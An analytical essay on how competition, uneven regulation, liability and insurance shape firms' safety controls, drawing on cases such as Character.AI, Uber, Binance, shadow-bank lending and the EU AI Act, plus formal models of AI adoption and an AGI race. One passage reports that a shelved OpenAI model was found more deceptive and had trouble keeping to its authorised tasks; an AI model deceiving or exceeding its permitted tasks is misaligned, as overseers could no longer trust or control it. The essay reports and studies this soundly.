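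Competition seems to have weakened testing for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two failures from this period that they think simple tests would have caught. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, because its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested an image generator on historical figures. Neither case proves that the companies would have tested more without a rival, but both companies had been more cautious before ChatGPT. Google lost an early lead because of its caution, but it has since caught up in model quality and kept its place in the industry.

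Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021, frustrated by its reluctance to release the system. They founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. It opened to the public in September 2022 and reached about 20 million monthly users. In its early years, it lacked strong protections for children, such as reliable age checks.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with its chatbots. Other families filed suits too. The company had full records of the conversations, which makes the case unlike social media, where the harm is spread thinly over many people. But these records do not prove that a chatbot caused a death, and the company contested the claim. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations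 with its characters, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle.

It is unclear how much the missing protection helped Character.AI grow. When it announced the restriction, the company said that less than a tenth of its users had reported being under 18. If that was accurate, it could have excluded minors from the start and still grown very large. But children often give a false age, and heavy users matter more to such a business than occasional ones. In any case, the founders did not have to wait to see how the company fared. In August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit over a death, Google hired them back and licensed the company's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

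OpenAI applied a control and accepted the delay when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

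A company loses little from a delay of a month or two unless customers leave very fast. A growth gap of 1 would take a rival from 1 to 50 percent of a market in under five years, but in one month it raises the ratio of the rival's share to everyone else's by less than 9 percent. OpenAI would lose much more if it had no successor nearly ready, or if customers had signed long contracts with a competitor in the meantime. No outsider can know what harm the shelved model would have done, so OpenAI gets little visible benefit from holding it back, and its managers can estimate the lost sales more easily.

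### The conditions that separate the cases

The firms that lost their markets and the firms that kept them differed more in how quickly someone with the power to stop them found out what they were doing than in how careless they seem to have been.

| Firm | Who bore most of the harm | Time until legal action | What the authorities could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A pedestrian | 8 days from the crash | Stop its tests in Arizona |
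| Cruise | A pedestrian | 22 days from the crash | Suspend its permits |
| Character.AI | Young users and their families | 8 months from the first death to lead to a lawsuit | Award damages |
| YouTube | Copyright owners | About 2 years from opening | Award damages, if the 1998 law allowed |
| Binance | Mostly victims of other people's crimes | About 6 years from opening to the guilty plea | Fine it and prosecute its managers |

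Speed matters so much because young firms grow quickly. A firm that doubles in size every year grows by 4 percent in 22 days and 64-fold in six years. By 2023, Binance could afford a penalty that would have closed it in 2018.

People can respond to harm only if they can see it, and a missing control can hide it. Binance filed no reports of suspicious activity because it was not looking for any. A clinic that does not audit its AI agent will record fewer errors than one that does, and a regulator who compares their records may conclude that the careless clinic is safer. Reports that do not depend on the firm, such as complaints from patients or checks by an outside doctor, would avoid this mistake. In both self-driving cases, the harm was visible without a report from the firm because the injured person lay in a public street.

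Tracing harm to a firm quickly is not enough to hold it fully liable. Copyright owners knew almost immediately that their programmes were on YouTube, but the law let the site keep operating as long as it responded to complaints. Similarly, the facts of a Tesla crash may be clear while the law divides the blame.

A regulator's power to suspend a licence seems to have made the biggest difference. In a lawsuit, the injured party has to prove harm and fault while the firm goes on trading. To stop Cruise's cars, California had only to decide that they were unsafe and that the company had misled it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation of self-driving as light, with several regulators mainly watching and gathering evidence, but think the constant threat of losing a licence kept companies in check. They add that aviation regulators were able to hold AI to existing safety standards because they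 can penalise companies that fall short. A regulator can also punish too broadly. If Waymo had lost its whole service over incidents in which nobody was hurt, other companies might have concluded that caution brings no advantage.

A firm with a lot to lose has a reason to be careful, which is why Google hesitated over both videos and chatbots. But this caution puts it at a disadvantage if its rival has little to lose, as Chane complained. The problem is worst when the rival is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for the harm even if it lost in court. Selling the company can have a similar effect. The founders of YouTube and Character.AI had made fortunes before any court decided a claim over the harm, and much of the legal risk passed to Google.

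These conditions tend to occur together, so a handful of cases cannot show how much each one matters. Uber and Cruise faced visible harm, quick attribution and a regulator that could stop them, so we cannot tell whether two of those would have been enough. The best comparison for judging the effect of a licence is between YouTube and Cruise, because outsiders traced the harm quickly in both cases. But the harms were very different, and a regulator is more willing to act over an injured pedestrian than over pirated video.

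The conditions suggest that, for AI-native firms, the danger varies by industry. An AI clinic that needs a medical licence is closer to Cruise's position, provided that someone notices its agent's mistakes. A company that sells companionship or informal financial advice usually needs no such permission, and the harm it causes may look like ordinary unhappiness or bad luck.

### Why famous cases cannot show how often laxity pays

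People know about YouTube and Binance because they won. Firms that ignored the same kinds of rules and failed early are mostly forgotten, so famous cases will make weak controls look more profitable than they are.

Suppose 1,000 start-ups enter an industry, 800 of them lax and 200 careful. If 5 percent of the lax firms and 10 percent of the careful ones become large, the industry will have 40 large firms that are lax and 20 that are careful. Someone who studied only these large firms would see that two thirds were lax, but could not tell that careful start-ups were twice as likely to become large.

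The record of the Viacom case contains some of the missing failures. In February 2005 one of YouTube's founders wrote that he wanted the site to be as popular as Napster, Kazaa and BitTorrent, three services known for sharing copyrighted files. A court order had shut down Napster in 2001. The Supreme Court ruled against another such service, Grokster, in June 2005, and the next month a second founder of YouTube wrote that the decision worried him. Grokster closed that November. These services also grew quickly while people used them to infringe copyright, but the courts did not protect them as they later protected YouTube.

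Cases of failure have the opposite bias. Investigators examined Uber's safety culture closely because a pedestrian had died. If the pedestrian had crossed a minute later, Uber would have had a better reputation with the same safety culture. Researchers who rate a firm's carefulness once they know what happened to it are likely to find that careless firms fail.

To test this fairly, researchers would take every firm that entered an industry in a given year and look at the controls it had at entry, before anyone knew the results. Cryptocurrency exchanges would suit this test because many opened within a few years of each other and their websites listed the identification new customers had to provide. Researchers could classify each exchange at its opening from archived copies of those pages, then compare growth, penalties and closures over the following decade. They would still have to account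 for differences in funding, since an exchange with rich backers can more easily pay for a compliance department and survive a long wait for customers.

Changes within one firm could help separate the effect of a control from that of money or talent. Binance's identity requirement of August 2021 is a possible example. If Binance's share of trading fell relative to exchanges whose rules stayed the same, the size of the fall would indicate how much business a large firm lost because of the control. It would not show how much Binance would have lost from the same control in 2017, when it was small and its customers could easily have gone elsewhere.

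## How uneven rules move business to less regulated firms

Binance avoided identity checks by breaking the law. A firm can also avoid a control legally, through regulatory arbitrage. Lawmakers often write rules for a particular type of business, such as a bank or a taxi company, and a new firm can sometimes sell much the same service without being that type of business. Some of the best measurements of this come from lending.

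### What happens to the total risk

Regulatory arbitrage begins when a rule raises costs for the firms it covers. These firms charge more, turn some customers away or take longer to serve them. Firms outside the rule can then offer those customers a better deal, and some of the business moves to them. The rule may still make every covered firm safer, but its effect on total risk depends on how much business moves and how careful the uncovered firms are.

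Suppose covered firms do all of an industry's 100,000 jobs a year and cause 200 accidents. A new rule halves their accident rate, but 30,000 jobs move to uncovered firms. The covered firms now cause 70 accidents. If the uncovered firms have the old accident rate, they cause 60, and the total falls to 130. If their rate is three times the old one, they cause 180, and the total rises to 250. The total stays at 200 if their rate is a little over twice the old one.

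A rule can reduce harm even when a lot of business moves to less regulated firms. Researchers cannot conclude that the rule failed just because business moved, unless they also know what happened at the firms that gained it.

### American mortgages after the financial crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators tightened many rules that applied to banks but not to "shadow banks", which lend without taking deposits. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) found that shadow banks' share of new home loans rose from roughly 30 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2015. Their share reached 75 percent among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serve less creditworthy borrowers. About a quarter of shadow banks' lending in 2015 came from "fintech" lenders, which take applications mainly online.

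Shadow banks might have grown because of the rules or because of better technology. To separate these causes, the study compared counties where the rules affected local banks to different degrees. Suppose shadow banks gained 15 percentage points in counties where the rules affected banks most and 10 points elsewhere. Borrowers in both groups of counties could apply online, so better technology would not easily explain the extra 5 points.

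The study, revised in 2018, made this comparison for four changes. Regulators required banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. They also counted mortgage servicing rights, which are rights to collect borrowers' payments for a fee, less toward meeting that requirement. Banks faced lawsuits over their conduct before and during the crisis. The government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a reputation for being lax, and moved its banks to a stricter one. In all four comparisons, banks lent less where they faced more constraints, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

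The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In slides on an earlier draft, Buchak and colleagues estimated that shadow banks gained 6.5 percentage points more in a county whose banks had average exposure to the lawsuits than in a county with none. The estimate fell by about two thirds once they allowed for big banks' share of the local market. Big banks may also have been retreating for other reasons.

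Fintech lenders and other shadow banks face similar rules, so comparing them is a way to study the effect of technology. Fintech lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest, or about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan, and still grew. Borrowers were apparently willing to pay for convenience.

Buchak and colleagues then built a model in which banks, fintech lenders and other shadow banks compete for borrowers and differ in their costs, convenience and regulatory burden. They infer, for example, that borrowers have come to prefer a lender's service if it raises its rates and still gains customers. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60 percent of shadow banks' gain of 20 percentage points, or 12 points, and online technology for about 30 percent, or 6 points. Other causes account for the rest. These contributions are inferred from interest rates and market shares, so the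 part attributed to regulation might include the effect of something else that held banks back after 2010.

The whole shift corresponds to a growth gap of about 0.11 a year. Regulation alone would have raised shadow banks' share of the market to 42 percent, a gap of about 0.07. At that rate, firms that together had 1 percent of a market would take about 25 years to reach 5 percent. Uneven rules moved a lot of mortgage business in eight years partly because shadow banks already had almost a third of it. AI-native firms usually start with far less, so uneven rules alone would not make them dominant soon.

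Some of the burden on banks also came from the lawsuits, which punished past conduct and had little to do with controls. A lender that opened in 2012 had no earlier conduct to be sued for. An AI-native firm has the same advantage over an incumbent with old claims to settle, even if both are equally careful now.

The loans that moved do not seem to have been much worse. According to the slides, shadow banks' loans were only 0.02 to 0.04 percent more likely to default. But that comparison uses loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that buy mortgages from both banks and shadow banks and set standards for the loans they accept. A control at a point every firm has to pass through is harder to avoid than a control on one type of firm. Companies that supply AI models could be such a point, if a clinic and a hospital both have to accept the same limits on what an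 agent can do.

Shadow banks sell nearly all their loans, mostly with a government guarantee, so taxpayers carry much of the risk. These lenders have no deposits to fall back on if buyers disappear, and the largest of them left the market immediately after the crisis. A low default rate on individual loans is weak evidence of whether they would survive another crisis.

Business moves only if firms outside the rules can do the work. In a separate paper on competition between banks and shadow banks, Buchak and colleagues found that banks kept well over 80 percent of "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. A lender often has to keep such a loan itself, which shadow banks lack the money to do. Seru (2019), a co-author of the mortgage study, reports in the lecture *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* that European banks' consumer business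 held up well against technology firms. One reason was that the technology firms lacked data on customers' transactions. European rules have begun to let customers share that data, so the protection may not last. An established hospital has a similar advantage over an AI clinic that cannot get the hospital's patient records.

### The 2013 guidance on risky company loans

Leveraged loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt. In March 2013, three US banking regulators issued guidance to discourage banks from making the riskiest ones. They said that debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings (before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) raised concerns in most industries. A company earning $50 million a year could therefore owe up to $300 million in total before a bank's supervisors were likely to object.

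Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos studied the effects of the guidance in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2017). The guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, which cut this lending only after regulators clarified their expectations in November 2014. Nonbank lenders then took over some of the business. Kim and co-authors did not find that these lenders had laxer standards than banks.

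They did find that non-bank lenders borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for the additional loans. Suppose a bank lends $200 million to an investment fund, which adds $100 million of its own and lends the $300 million to an indebted company. If the company fails and the fund recovers only $150 million, the fund loses its $100 million and the bank loses $50 million. The bank is safer than if it had made the whole loan, but it still carries some of the risk, which its supervisors may find harder to see. A hospital could similarly refuse to let an AI agent prescribe but send patients to an outside service whose agent does.

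The guidance probably did not start the shift. Seru cites a study in which non-banks' share of funding for syndicated loans (loans made jointly by several lenders) rose from about 20 percent in 1992 to 70 percent in 2014. The study found that capital rules on banks were an important cause. He also describes a 2010 accounting change that led some banks to tighten their personal lending. In the affected counties, applications to online lenders that match borrowers with investors rose by 25 percent, but that was only 7 more applications per 100,000 people because the business was still tiny.

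Regulators can close such a gap by extending the rule to the uncovered firms or by relaxing it for everyone else. They relaxed it for leveraged loans. Seru notes that regulators had reversed several parts of the guidance since 2017. In December 2025, two of the three agencies withdrew from it, partly because it had pushed this lending to firms outside their supervision. Regulatory arbitrage can thus lead regulators to remove a control even from the firms that had kept it. In April 2026, the banking agencies left generative AI out of their guidance on models. They gave a different reason, the technology's novelty, but the decision also narrowed the gap between banks and their rivals by reducing what is expected of banks.

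### How Uber grew until the law adapted

Some firms plan to change the rules, not just avoid them. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) apply the term to businesses whose plans depend significantly on changing the law. Such firms, including Uber's ride-hailing business, operate where the law is unclear, try to enter markets before regulators respond, grow "too big to ban" and ask their users for political support.

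Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab. That October the city and the state ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating, arguing that it was a technology company that connected riders with drivers. In September 2013 California created a new legal category for such firms. They had to check drivers' criminal records, inspect cars and carry $1 million of insurance per incident. Unlike many cities' taxi rules, the state's rules did not limit the number of cars.

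California kept several protective controls and dropped a restriction that mainly shielded taxi owners from competition. Other places first tried to keep Uber out. Las Vegas and San Antonio banned it and later let it in, according to a commentary from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets.

To protect passengers, Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint-based background checks, though people disagree about how much fingerprinting adds to other checks. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum in May 2016 to replace the rule. Voters kept it, and both companies stopped operating in the city. A year later, the companies had persuaded the state of Texas to pass a law that overrode Austin's rule and did not require fingerprints, and both returned.

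*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), a law journal article, is more favourable to such firms, citing "overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback and dynamism". Taxi rules had survived in many cities despite passengers' complaints, and legislators learned much more about what the public wanted once people could try an alternative.

Users judge a service by what they can see. A passenger notices a short wait but not a missing background check. If an AI clinic offers appointments within minutes, thousands of satisfied patients may campaign for it while a patient whose cancer it missed does not yet know about the error. People harmed by a service they never used have even less influence on such a campaign.

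A regulator is in a stronger position if firms need its permission before they start operating, as Cruise did. Uber started without permission, and many voters were already using it by the time their cities had decided how to classify it.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Even a law that covers every firm affects them unequally if some are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the damages they would owe. Suppose a firm's AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected loss is $10 million a year (0.01 × $1 billion). A precaution costing $1 million a year would remove the risk.

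A firm that could pay the full $1 billion would take the precaution. A firm with $5 million in assets has an expected liability of $50,000 a year (0.01 × $5 million), so it saves money by skipping the precaution, even though the precaution prevents ten times as much harm as it costs.

In general, if p is the yearly chance of the accident, A the firm's assets and c the cost of a precaution that prevents it, a firm that cares only about money takes the precaution if:

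p × A > c

In this example, A has to be more than $100 million, assuming the harm is at least that large. The judgment-proof firm's costs are also $950,000 a year lower than its careful competitor's, so it can charge less and grow faster.

This calculation leaves out the firm's expected future value. If a start-up owns $5 million of equipment but its owners expect the company to be worth $200 million, an accident that closes it would cost them $200 million. The expected loss is then $2 million a year, and they take the precaution. A promising start-up may therefore be careful, while one about to run out of money has little reason to be.

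Large firms can create judgment-proof ones by giving dangerous work to small, separate companies. Ringleb and Wiggins studied this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), looking at hazards such as toxic substances that cause disease decades after workers inhale them. The damages are large, so a firm has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the long delay gives it time to arrange this. A manufacturer can stop making a toxic part itself and buy it from a small supplier. The supplier pays out its profits each year and closes before anyone falls ill.

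Ringleb and Wiggins compared the entry of small firms across US industries between 1967 and 1980, and estimated that the incentive to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent. The estimate depends on separating the effect of liability from other reasons small firms entered dangerous industries, such as large companies' general move towards buying parts from outside suppliers.

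Later evidence supports only part of this account. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* studied accidental pollution releases in US states that introduced strict liability, which makes polluters pay even if they were not careless. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, since they are partly sheltered from liability, but their number did not necessarily grow.

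The reduction appeared only once the study accounted for the possibility that pollution leads states to adopt strict liability. If states with many spills are the most likely to pass such laws, a simple comparison will make the laws look useless. The result depends on how well the study handled that problem, but it is still evidence against the idea that judgment-proof firms make liability pointless. Some dangerous work may move to those firms, but liability can still reduce total harm if larger firms become careful enough.

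A company with a dozen employees can now rent computing power and buy access to a leading AI model, which lets it serve many people while owning almost nothing that a court could seize. It can escape liability most easily when the harm takes years to appear, as with bad pension advice, because it may have closed by then.

### Rules that keep new firms out

A rule that covers every firm can have the opposite effect and protect incumbents, because much of the cost of following it is fixed. If legal advice and a data protection officer cost €50,000 a year, a firm earning €100 million spends 0.05 percent of its revenue on them, while a firm earning €100,000 spends half.

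The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and applies to any firm that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

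They reasoned that developers of existing apps already know what those apps earn, and remove the ones that no longer earn enough to justify the cost of compliance. Developers of new apps have to guess what they will earn, so higher costs deter some apps that would have become popular. Consistent with this, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32 percent, not counting the value of better privacy. Apps did collect less personal information after the law, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

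The loss of a third of all apps is probably not due to the GDPR alone. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps in the same period, and Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, had no comparable drop. Most app revenue came from outside Europe, so many developers could have withdrawn from Europe and kept their apps available elsewhere. Because the law applied so widely, the researchers had no good comparison group of unaffected apps in the Play Store.

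Their survey of 650 German app developers avoids this problem because the developers gave their reasons. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers still in business in October 2019, so it could have missed those the law affected most. The results suggest that the GDPR kept out some products, but perhaps far fewer than the Play Store figures imply.

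Such a rule helps AI safety by slowing down AI-native firms that might otherwise take business from incumbents, and by preventing them from gaining an advantage by leaving out the control. But it also keeps out careful newcomers, some of which might have been safer than the incumbents. A rule that applies to every firm can therefore still favour incumbents. Lawmakers can reduce the fixed cost without weakening the protection by giving small firms simpler forms or free advice, but exempting small firms from the control itself creates another opportunity for regulatory arbitrage.

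### Which firms the AI rules cover

The EU's AI Act faces exactly this choice. The law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains in a summary of the timetable. Its main rules for "high-risk" systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from another law firm, gives these dates:

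| What the rules cover | When they apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Unlike an adoption friction, this delay holds back the controls rather than the risky uses. During the extra 16 months, a lender can use AI to judge borrowers without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although other laws still apply. The delay helps safety only if it improves the eventual rules enough to make up for the months without them. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell firms how to comply, were not ready. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that with the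 changes "Brussels only bought (itself) more time".

The timetable also gives firms a reason to hurry. According to Orrick, a listed high-risk system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Suppose an online lender and a bank begin building similar credit-scoring systems at the same time. The lender, which doesn't have the bank's internal controls, launches in November 2027 and is exempt. The bank's committees take two months longer, so its system has to comply. The exemption may not last long, because firms update AI products often, but that depends on which updates count as substantial.

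The Act applies its high-risk rules to small firms but treats them more leniently. The amendments extend several measures for small and medium-sized businesses to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets. These companies can use simpler documents and get priority access to "sandboxes", where firms test products under a regulator's supervision. They also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for smaller ones. A qualifying company with a turnover of €100 million would therefore owe at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

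Simpler documents reduce the kind of fixed cost that deterred app developers. A lower fine makes a violation cheaper, which helps a careful small firm only if it breaks the rules by accident. The number of employees is also a poor guide to how much harm an AI-native firm could do. If a firm as small as Gamma, which makes presentation software, gave medical advice, it could affect more people than a large hospital.

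Some of the Act's rules apply to companies regardless of their size or how early they launched. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Thresholds based on computing power cover a different group, the developers of the largest models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. A California law in effect since January 2026 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and imposes its fullest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

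These thresholds spare small developers the cost of rules meant for the most capable models, but computing power is an imperfect measure of capability. Suppose a dangerous ability requires 2 × 10^25 operations this year, and better methods cut that to a third by next year. A developer could then produce the same ability with about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which partly solves this problem if it notices the model in time.

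An AI-native clinic or lender that buys access to someone else's model is normally far below any such threshold. Its obligations depend on the rules for its own industry, which may assume that a person makes the decisions. A state can respond by changing those rules for one firm at a time.

On 5 October 2026, Utah began an experiment that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

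These stages would catch frequent mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 contained a serious error, the chance of finding none would be 90 percent in the first 100 prescriptions and 61 percent in the first 500. Those odds are probably acceptable for acne creams, but they would be much less reassuring for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000. A state that extends the pilot to more dangerous drugs should therefore also lengthen the stages.

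The pilot is itself an uneven rule, since it gives Nolla a freedom that competitors without an agreement lack. But Nolla obtained permission before it had many customers, and the state decided in advance how oversight would loosen, whereas Uber had grown large in many cities before those cities settled on any conditions. Success in Utah might still put pressure on other states to offer AI companies similar terms, or more favourable ones with fewer checks.

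### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a judgment-proof firm consider harm it could not pay for. If the law required the firm with $5 million in assets to insure for the full $1 billion, it would face a much higher premium without the $1 million precaution. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $10 million a year without the precaution and nothing with it, so the firm would take the precaution.

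This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise the insurer has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and the firm saves $1 million by skipping the precaution. Victims would receive compensation, but the accident would be as likely as before. The cover must also be large enough. With a limit of $50 million, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by only $500,000 a year, which is less than the precaution costs.

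*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes firms more careful. An insured firm has less reason to avoid accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by making the firm pay part of each loss, inspecting its work, charging less if it is safer, or refusing coverage. They can also fund safety research. Insurance reduces harm if these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

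Insurers have enforced safety codes and spread good practices in some industries, but in others they have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged firms to tick boxes and hide information. Competition between insurers can produce its own race to the bottom, because an insurer that demands expensive tests will lose business to one that does not, unless its premiums are low enough to offset the cost of the tests.

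Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that the major AI developers insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. They would preferably do so through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A single insurer would not have to relax its standards to compete, and each developer would have a reason to care about the others' safety because it would share their losses. The law would not let a developer use an insurer it owned alone, because the risk would then stay with the developer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in the idea but did not fund the research.

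Premiums would be hard to set because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. If the true chance of a $1 billion accident were 1 percent, the fair premium would be $10 million, but an insurer that estimated the chance at 5 percent would charge $50 million. Firms would be careless if premiums were too low, while overcharging would close careful start-ups, as the GDPR's fixed costs may have closed some apps. A firm with $5 million couldn't pay even the correct premium unless it took the precaution or found investors who thought the business was worth the risk.

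Trout sees less need for insurers to improve safety where accidents are small or mainly hurt a firm's own customers, because those customers can go elsewhere. That reasoning is weaker for an AI clinic whose patients cannot judge its advice. Such clinics cause many small accidents rather than one huge one, so insurers would soon have enough claims to price the risk. A state could require clinics to carry insurance to get a licence, much as California required ride-hailing companies to carry $1 million of insurance.

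## What formal models say about competition, safety and waiting

Compulsory insurance is meant to make firms pay for the harm they cause, and whether they do so also matters a great deal in formal models of AI safety. A formal model specifies who makes the decisions, what they can choose and what they stand to gain or lose. Researchers then use it to work out what those decision-makers would do. Some models describe AI developers and others describe firms that adopt AI. Results about developers do not automatically hold for adopters, because a clinic that buys an AI agent is not competing to invent one.

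### Waiting to learn about harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the adopters of a new technology, such as generative AI. The economy has many industries, and each can switch to the new technology or keep an old one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, industries already using it suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

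Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is. In the numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

In simplified form, an industry should adopt the new technology if:

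this year's gain > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The loss is everything society would lose from then on if the industry were stuck with the harmful technology. At the start of the paper's example, μ × λ × η is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent a year. If the possible loss from a use of AI is £300 million, its expected cost is £1.5 million a year, and society should wait unless the yearly benefit is greater. After 20 years without a disaster, the expected cost falls to about £630,000 a year, provided the possible loss has not grown.

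The best path is therefore gradual, and the industries that could do the least harm adopt first. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. With these numbers, the model's formula implies that no industry adopts for about 18 years, half have adopted by year 35, and the rest follow within about eight years. The wait is so long partly because the two technologies start out equally good in this example, so switching early brings little benefit.

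If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Contrary to what we would normally expect, faster progress is a reason to adopt later in this model, because a more capable technology also does more damage if it proves harmful, and a short delay gives up little compared with a long future of rapid growth. The result depends on the assumptions that damage grows in proportion to capability and is larger than the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

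Private firms adopt too early because they pay for only part of the damage. If a firm would bear £50 million of the £300 million loss, its expected cost is £250,000 a year, so it adopts the technology for any gain above that. Firms in the model adopt too early even though none has a rival in its own industry, so competition isn't the cause, though it might make them adopt even earlier.

Industries may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax across industries cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators could bar the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date and let the others choose freely. Incidental frictions are not targeted at the most dangerous industries in this way.

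The model's most important assumption about whether waiting helps safety is that society learns at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology. This means society would learn as much from a year in which AI projects sat in an IT queue as from a year of trials. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use, but they accept that early adoption may help people learn. If people learn mainly from use, trying AI in a few places under supervision, as Utah is doing with acne prescriptions, would be better than having everyone wait.

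### Racing despite an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

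There is also a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

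An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it first, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $300 billion. A rival is already building it, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. A firm that stays out expects to lose $90 billion. If it joins the race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32 percent, but the firm has a 50 percent chance of being first if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then $62 billion (0.32 × 300 − 0.68 × 0.5 × 100), so it joins. Yet even a firm certain to be first would expect to lose $28 billion (0.32 × 300 − 0.68 × 100), and neither firm would lose anything if both stayed out.

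*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter developers at all. In the example, if joining left the risk at 30 percent, the firm would expect to lose $90 billion whether or not it joined, so only the prize would affect its decision. The same would be true if a catastrophe cost $3 trillion. But this holds only if a firm's own choice makes little difference to the risk. If joining raised the risk from 30 to 45 percent, the firm's expected loss would rise by $45 billion, which is more than the $27.5 billion its chance at the prize is worth, and it would stay out.

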